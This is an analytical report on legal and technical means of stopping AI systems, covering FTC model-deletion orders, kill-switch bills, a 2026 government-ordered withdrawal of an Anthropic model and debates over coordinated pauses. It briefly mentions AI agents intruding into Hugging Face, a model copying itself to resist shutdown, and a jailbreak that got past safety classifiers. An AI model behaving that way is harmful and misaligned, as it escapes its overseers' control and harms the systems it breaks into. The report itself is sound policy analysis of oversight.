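The most serious objection is that someone could abuse the power to cut off service. Cloudflare at first resisted dropping Kiwi Farms because it feared setting a precedent for policing online speech, and a body that authorises chips would have far more power than Cloudflare. It could disable a foreign rival's data centres or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable and considers the political obstacles greater than the technical ones. Anyone who stole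 the signing keys could also issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy of the keys, through accident or sabotage, would permanently disable the chips.

Petrie suggests keeping backups of the keys in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but a shutdown easier. If n governments hold keys and any k of them can issue a licence, a thief would need k keys, while n − k + 1 governments could shut the chips down by refusing to sign. With five governments and five required signatures, theft would be very difficult, but any one government could switch off everyone's chips. With three required signatures, a shutdown would take three refusals, but a thief would need only three keys.

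## Legal orders that follow a party to its next host

Amazon could keep Parler off its own servers but not off SkySilk's. A court or regulator can do more, because its order binds the party itself and stays in force when the party changes suppliers, premises or owners. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used such an order to make a company destroy models it had trained.

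### Everalbum's models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users with no way to turn it off, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. According to JD Supra, the FTC also alleged that Everalbum had used the photos to develop face-recognition software for its business line, Paravision.

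If the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company would have kept what it had built from them. Earlier settlements had allowed this. According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the case with those of Google, which paid $170 million, and Facebook, which paid $5 billion, because both had kept their algorithms.

The Everalbum order also covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers who analysed the settlement, thought it was the FTC's first settlement to do so. Without the words "in part", Everalbum might have added some lawfully collected photos, retrained the model and kept it. It is less clear whether the order would cover a new model distilled from the old model's answers.

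Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that a year later the company also had to file a compliance report, which the FTC would publish. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, since anyone with access can copy weights quickly and further training may make a derived model hard to recognise. But an executive who lied would risk prosecution, and any engineer who knew about a hidden copy could report it. The threat of prosecution probably works better on a company with many employees than on someone working alone.

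The company stayed in face recognition after the order. Ever was defunct by the time of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021). Paravision said that it had released a new model in September 2020, about eight months before the order became final, and had trained it without Ever users' photos. It also kept the engineers who had learned from building the old model.

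The FTC went further in a later case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. As well as deleting its models, Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete what they had received, and it could not use face recognition in its shops for five years. A ban on use makes a hidden copy of a model less useful, because a shop can't easily conceal that it is using face recognition.

### Companies that change their form

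A company under an order might close and reopen under another name, with the same people and equipment. Lawmakers met this trick long before AI. FTC orders normally bind a company's "successors and assigns", meaning whoever takes over its business or its rights. For injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, the main American rule is Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. An injunction binds:

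- the parties to the case;
- their officers, agents, employees and lawyers;
- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them.

All of them must have actual notice of the order.

In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the US Supreme Court applied this thinking to the sale of a business. A federal labour board had ordered Golden State to rehire a driver it had unlawfully dismissed and to pay his lost wages. Golden State then sold the business to a buyer that knew about the order and kept the business running much as before. The Court held that the board could require the new owner to rehire the driver and hold both companies liable for his lost wages.

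The rule is weaker against people who leave. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a court had ordered a businessman to stop infringing a patent. One of his salesmen later left, started his own business and infringed the same patent. A federal appeals court held that the salesman was not in contempt, because he was acting for himself. An injunction against an AI laboratory would probably not stop a researcher from leaving and independently doing similar work for a competitor. But it might bind a whole team that left, took the laboratory's files and investors with them, and continued the forbidden project.

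Debts are less likely than injunctions to pass to the buyer of a business. In most American states, a company that buys another's assets does not take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to, the sale defrauds creditors, the deal amounts to a merger, or the buyer is the old company continuing under a new name. A laboratory that owed large damages could therefore sell its model weights and chips to an unconnected buyer for a fair price, and the buyer could run the model without owing the victims anything.

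Britain also has rules that follow individuals. A court can disqualify an unfit director from running any company for two to 15 years. A separate rule covers "phoenix" companies, the successors to failed ones. For five years after a company goes into insolvent liquidation, anyone who was a director in the year before it may not help run a business with the same or a confusingly similar name, unless a court allows it or another exception applies. Breaking either rule is a crime and can make the person liable for the new company's debts.

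The name rule only stops the director from trading on the old company's reputation, since the director may still open the same kind of business under a different name. Disqualification is harder to escape, but it only bars the director from managing a company, so a disqualified director could still train models as an employee.

### When the order is too narrow or the party is abroad

An order can also fail because of its wording. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, and a trial court issued an injunction against it. As Perez recounts, the department then withdrew the halt and issued a second one with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees, but an appeals court reversed the decision because the injunction covered only the first halt. Similarly,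 if a regulator bans a named version of a model, the developer might retrain it slightly and release it under another name. The Everalbum order avoided this problem by identifying the forbidden models by how they were developed.

Orders are harder to enforce across national borders. Datalink, a Canadian distributor, sold network devices made by another company, Equustek, as its own. After Equustek sued, Datalink left British Columbia and kept selling over the internet from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the goods to new pages. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. Within months, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of that order in the United States.

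The Canadian courts could not reach the seller, so they gave the order to a company the seller needed. The AI equivalents would be a large cloud provider or a site like Hugging Face. But other courts may be unwilling to cooperate. Perez contrasts the Canadian decision with a 2019 ruling by the European Union's top court, which declined to require Google to remove links worldwide under European privacy law.

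A regulator can also attach an order to a thing, whoever owns it. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The order covered US airlines and all US airspace, so an airline could not escape it by selling its aircraft to a US competitor. Selling abroad would not have helped much either, because China had grounded the model two days earlier and Europe one day earlier. Every aircraft needed specified repairs before it could fly again. A ban on a particular set of model weights could work the same way, but it could be harder to enforce, because officials may not know that a copy exists, whereas airliners have registration numbers and land at airports.

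### SB 1047's full shutdown

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In an early version, a full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's custody or control. Makers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the definition. In the final version, it meant ceasing to train the model and ceasing to operate the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer".

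A developer could therefore have complied while thousands of people went on running copies they had downloaded or stolen. To prevent theft, the bill would separately have required developers to have protections against unauthorised access in place before training began. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run a model, if the customer had rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

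Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a shutdown capability.

### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of the problem, because a switch is useless unless somebody has the authority and the evidence to use it. *The Law of Stop* asks four questions about any stop:

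1. What is it technically possible to stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

One company may run an AI agent's model, a second may run the program that gives the model its tools and passwords, and a third may own the servers. Each can halt only part of the system. If the developer cuts off the model, for instance, tasks the agent has already scheduled may still run elsewhere.

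Perez also gives an example of a stop that did not last. In July 2013, an engineer parked a crude oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and set too few hand brakes. A locomotive caught fire, and firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine that supplied the air brakes. The air pressure leaked, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped. Perez finds that AI law largely lacks equivalent rules, such as requirements that must be met before a halted system can resume.

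### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents under instructions Perez had fixed in advance, and Perez decided the hard cases. After excluding incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the remaining 1,213.

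Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two coders agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, if anything. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two coders who mostly answer "no stop" will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 63% of the incidents by chance. They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32.

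The finding that most systems kept running is therefore more reliable than the explanation of what was missing. Perez concludes that in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and other autonomous systems, the technical means to intervene were more often missing.

People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80% figure implies, because an event is less likely to reach the news or the database if an operator notices a fault and switches the system off before it harms anyone. But the categories record how a system stopped and not whether it restarted, so some of the roughly 240 stopped systems may have been running again within days.

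Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Stops at every site

Perez proposes two main remedies. Whoever controls a site where an agentic system can be halted would have to stay able to halt it there, and a public authority would gain emergency power to order infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, to halt a system. Perez would also give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need and require preparations in case a stop fails.

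How much the first duty would help depends on how the activity is arranged. Suppose that an agent needs three sites at once (a model, a program and a server) and that each site's attempt to stop it succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any one success stops the agent, so the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. But if three complete copies run on separate hosts, all three attempts must succeed, and the chance falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. Perez's duty would therefore work well against an agent that depends on several companies but much less well against a model that has spread, especially as some of the hosts may not know what they are running.

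Adding ways to stop a system also makes it easier to stop one wrongly. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Each site would need to verify who gave the order.

The emergency power fills a more important gap, because it could work even when nobody knows who is responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In those four days, a regulator could not have known which developer to give an order to, but it could have told a cloud provider to disconnect the servers involved. The power would do little to stop a model running on a laptop or a server abroad. It could also do great damage if officials used it carelessly, since hospitals and banks may depend on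 the same servers. Perez accepts that the law must weigh the risk of stopping too much against the risk of stopping too little, and notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the drilling halt and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Current law and bills

No American law written specifically for AI lets officials halt a running system, according to Perez. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive. Members of Congress have since proposed powers to halt running systems, and the European Union already has some.

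| | Status | Copies held by others | Successors | Foreign hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Not covered | No explicit rule | Investigation only, unless the developer controls them |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Not mentioned in published summaries | Not mentioned in published summaries | Not mentioned in published summaries |
| EU AI Act | In force, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Only indirectly | A company that changes a model enough becomes responsible for the new version | Covered if the model is on the EU market |

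Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would apply to companies that offer outsiders models costing more than $100 million in computing power and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Disobeying could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

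Unlike the FTC's order, a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the weights. This helps investigators and lets the company restore the service if the order was a mistake. But it also leaves the company with everything it needs to start again, so the shutdown lasts only as long as someone enforces it. The bill provides for audits and on-site inspections to check compliance.

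The bill has no clause on successors, and its revenue threshold might exclude them. If a company under an order sold its model to an unconnected startup, the startup would have earned nothing from the model in the previous year, so it might not count as a covered company at first. Moving the model to a sister company would work less well, because the bill counts the revenue of affiliates under common control. The government could also ask a court for an injunction, which under Rule 65(d) would bind anyone who knowingly helped the original company evade it.

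The bill also provides no way to stop copies outside the company's control. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the possibility of a model resisting a switch by copying itself across the internet. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident that can justify an order, but the order would still go to the developer. Abroad, the bill allows the Secretary only to investigate, and only where other applicable law permits it.

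The EU AI Act reaches further across borders because it applies to American and Chinese providers that offer models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a provider could comply by leaving Europe and keep the model running everywhere else.

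European law places duties on some people who use downloaded weights, which a recall cannot delete. A company that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. Someone who substantially retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, and smaller alterations, such as removing safeguards, fall far below that. The Commission can also act against the new provider, but it has to find the provider first.

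The SAFE AI Act is less advanced. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline as including "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". By 4 December there was a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the bill would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal use or release, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

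Blocking a release would limit copying better than any later order could, because outsiders would not yet have the weights unless someone had leaked or stolen them. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so during those 18 months the government would depend mainly on halting models that its own evaluators had not yet tested.

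## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and pauses that rivals do not share

The US government has already halted a running AI model once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The two were the same model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to both versions, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

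### From the order to the cut-off

On Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes, without describing the threat. Anthropic left the models running.

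The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites lawyers who considered it the first use of export controls against access to a running model, as opposed to chips or weights. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, he called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

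The programmer Simon Willison had a script send Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. Willison (2026) logged a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59, less than five hours after the letter. The stop took effect this quickly because Anthropic obeyed the order and, unlike Meta with LLaMA, had never given out the weights. Anthropic disputed the order, but it has its offices in San Francisco and was preparing to sell shares to the American public, so it could hardly have moved abroad within days.

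Because the weights survived, Anthropic could also restore the service quickly once the government agreed. It sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rejected its first round of changes as insufficient, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. On 26 June the government let Mythos return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

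### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they were below Mythos's level.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing special. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed the report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that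 people defending software normally ask.

The directive is still unpublished, so the government may have had reasons that outsiders can't assess. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Both sides may have been partly right. Anthropic tested what Amazon's researchers had obtained, whereas officials may have worried about what a similar jailbreak would expose next. Anthropic's own description of its models gives that worry some support. According to the company, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities. But if Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have found the same flaws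 with models that stayed online.

### Where the users went

Many Fable users seem to have moved to Anthropic's next-best model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the public *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) of 297 software developers who had used Fable in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can label pull requests with the model that helped write them. While Fable was available, 82.3% of the labelled pull requests were labelled with Fable. During the suspension, 0.9% were labelled with Fable and 74.6% with Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

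Their output did not fall during the suspension. Including work done without Claude, each developer opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua also compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, to remove changes that affected everyone. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may well be zero.

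Fable may still have been better. Even before its release, projects accepted more than 90% of these developers' pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the changes had been accepted by the developers who submitted them. Developers also had only three days to come to depend on the new model. After Fable returned, only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named it, though Anthropic's subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it.

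We cannot tell from Hua's labels how many people switched to other companies' models, and the other evidence is limited. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that after the withdrawal, MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, was the third most popular model among Kilo's users on one model marketplace. Kilo sells access to such models, so it had a reason to advertise this. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are turning to less erratic suppliers, which is plausible but hard to check.

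No rival model of similar ability was available during the suspension. OpenAI had one, GPT-5.6, but was withholding it under protest at the government's request, as Perez recounts. OpenAI released it on 9 July, and by 12 July Willison (2026) judged its strongest version clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos. If Fable had stayed offline, its users would have had an equivalent within four weeks of losing it, and probably sooner if the government had not been restraining both companies. A laboratory that pauses voluntarily cannot restrain its rivals in this way.

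### The argument against pausing alone

Many people in the industry think that a pause by one laboratory would be pointless for this reason. The argument runs:

1. Rivals will fill the gap.
2. They will do so quickly.
3. They will be no safer.
4. So the pause achieves nothing, or does harm.

Anthropic has defended versions of this view. In May 2026 it argued that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) also quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

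(1) is clearly true of customers, who can switch in minutes. It is less clear that rivals would do the research the paused laboratory would have done. They are already working about as fast as they can, so they would speed up only to the extent that they gained the laboratory's customers, investors, chips or staff. Some might slow down, because they learn from the leader's products and train on its models' answers (distillation). *America First* suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation. The size of the effect depends on how much those models rely on distillation.

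(2) depends on the laboratory's lead. Suppose it is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for P months while everyone else continues at the same speed. The world's most capable model then arrives later by L or P months, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory with a one-month lead pauses for a year, the delay is one month. The dates of Fable and GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June was a month at most.

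Open-weight models were further behind. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and British and American government testers examined its hacking skills. In one test, the model had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that web browsers use to run programs. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never managed the most serious result, which was to make the target run any code the attacker chose, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results show what the models can do, not what they will do for an ordinary customer. A pause might therefore delay access to the most dangerous abilities by some months for people who want a model without safeguards, even if a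 rival company matched those abilities within weeks.

K3 supports premise (3), since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The premise is weaker when the rival is another leading American company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Every laboratory can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and the premise then gives each a reason to keep going. If they are all about equally careful, a pause by one does not give the lead to a less careful developer, though it may still be futile.

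Even if (1) to (3) are true, (4) doesn't quite follow, because a short pause can have other benefits. It gives the developer time to fix something. During the 19 days, Anthropic built its new classifier and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although it might have done both without an order. A pause can also inform other people, if the laboratory explains what worried it. And it sets an example, since a leading company can evidently stop for a while and keep its place among the leaders. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

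Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, gives the example more weight. Irving defends a unilateral pause in which a laboratory announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody else follows. Being able to resume limits the damage if the pause fails. Irving is replying to Scott Alexander, a blogger who had argued against unilateral pauses, and accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. But Irving admits a difficulty with conditional pauses. The laboratory would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

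### When would a laboratory want to pause?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose that each of two laboratories values a pause by both at 3, a race by both at 1, racing while its rival pauses at 4, and pausing while its rival races at 0. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

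The leaders of these companies say they fear a reckless race even if they win it. If they mean this, racing alone may be worth only 2 to them. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Pausing is therefore better whenever p is more than a half.

The two cases need different remedies. In the first, a laboratory won't pause however good the evidence that its rival will, so someone has to penalise racing. In the second, the laboratory only needs good evidence that its rival will pause too. Much of the disagreement over the proposals made in 2026 is about which case describes the AI companies.

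### From a dropped promise to proposals for shared limits

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

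Anthropic had a reasonable case if its lead was only about a month, since stopping alone would have given the world very little extra time. But regulators and rivals could also learn in advance from the old promise what Anthropic considered too dangerous, and keeping it required little of the company until its models reached that level of danger.

By July the idea of slowing down together had support inside every major American laboratory. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of these companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not call for a pause. Nolan (2026) reported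 the number of signatures a day after publication in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls developing such tools "building the brakes" and argues that having the option to slow down is valuable even for people who don't yet want to use it.

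Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this straight away.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
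- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways of verifying compliance.

Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. With current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. No single laboratory with a lead of a few weeks could provide that much time. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

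Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the companies could restrain themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A newsletter summarising the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), criticised Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank severely. In the game above, evaluators can raise p, but they can't change what a company gains by racing. Amodei's plan does call on governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Amodei had published a second essay by early December, and its principles for legislation include a speed limit on self-improving AI, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the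 Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick was *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p₁, then p₂ and so on for N tokens, its perplexity is

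exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives each model a single score, which would help companies that don't trust each other.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push laboratories towards *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company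 could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

### What a shared limit would have to cover

Kaplan's objection is an example of work moving to whatever the limit leaves out, which can also happen inside one company. If the limit applies only to public releases, a laboratory can keep stronger models to itself and use them to speed up its own research, which is the acceleration the July signatories feared. *America First* describes this as an advantage, because American companies could release new abilities more slowly and still keep their lead. But a limit meant to slow automated research has to cover internal use as well as training and release.

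One way to close such gaps is to limit the danger directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, assessed by independent organisations, and gives the example of requiring companies to create less than a 1% existential risk per month. That is a high ceiling, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would create a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). It is also doubtful that anyone could measure such a risk to within a percentage point. The AI Futures Project accepts that this approach would need more preparation than simpler limits and would be hard to carry out well. For instance, the assessors would have to recognise when a company's models were automating AI research.

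The limit also has to bind every company that could cross it, including new ones founded by people who leave the old ones. A rule that names today's leaders would encourage investors to fund other companies, so the limit would work better if it applied to an activity, such as training above a certain scale, whoever carried it out. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes how companies might act together. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses the relevant work, the others learn of the result and pause similar work, and all resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Without government approval, this could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

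Finally, American rules alone would leave China free to continue. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who want a pause already have something like this in mind. It estimates that the more modest safety rules now under discussion would set the United States back only 1–2% in its race with China.

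The June directive may have made an international limit harder to negotiate. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for its own system. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading anyway. Countries that agreed not to build models above a shared limit would probably want guaranteed access to the permitted ones, because otherwise they would have a strong reason to develop their own outside the agreement.

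## The retirement of GPT-4o and attempts to rebuild it

A government order took Fable away from its users for 19 days, whereas OpenAI itself chose to withdraw GPT-4o, a model it had released in May 2024. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days, and removed it again in February 2026. By then some people regarded GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they tried to use other models to recreate the character they knew.

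### ChatGPT, the API and the weights

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access immediately and many protested. Sam Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and paying customers could soon choose it again, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI could bring the model back quickly because it still had the weights, the servers and the users, and did not need anyone else's agreement.

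On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of the second removal. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* objected that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching other users to GPT-5. If so, more than 0.1% of users would have used GPT-4o had it been as easy to reach as the newer models.

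This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. But leaving ChatGPT was only one of three things that could happen to the model:

- **Removal from ChatGPT.** Most users lost GPT-4o on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers until 3 April to use it in chatbots they had customised.
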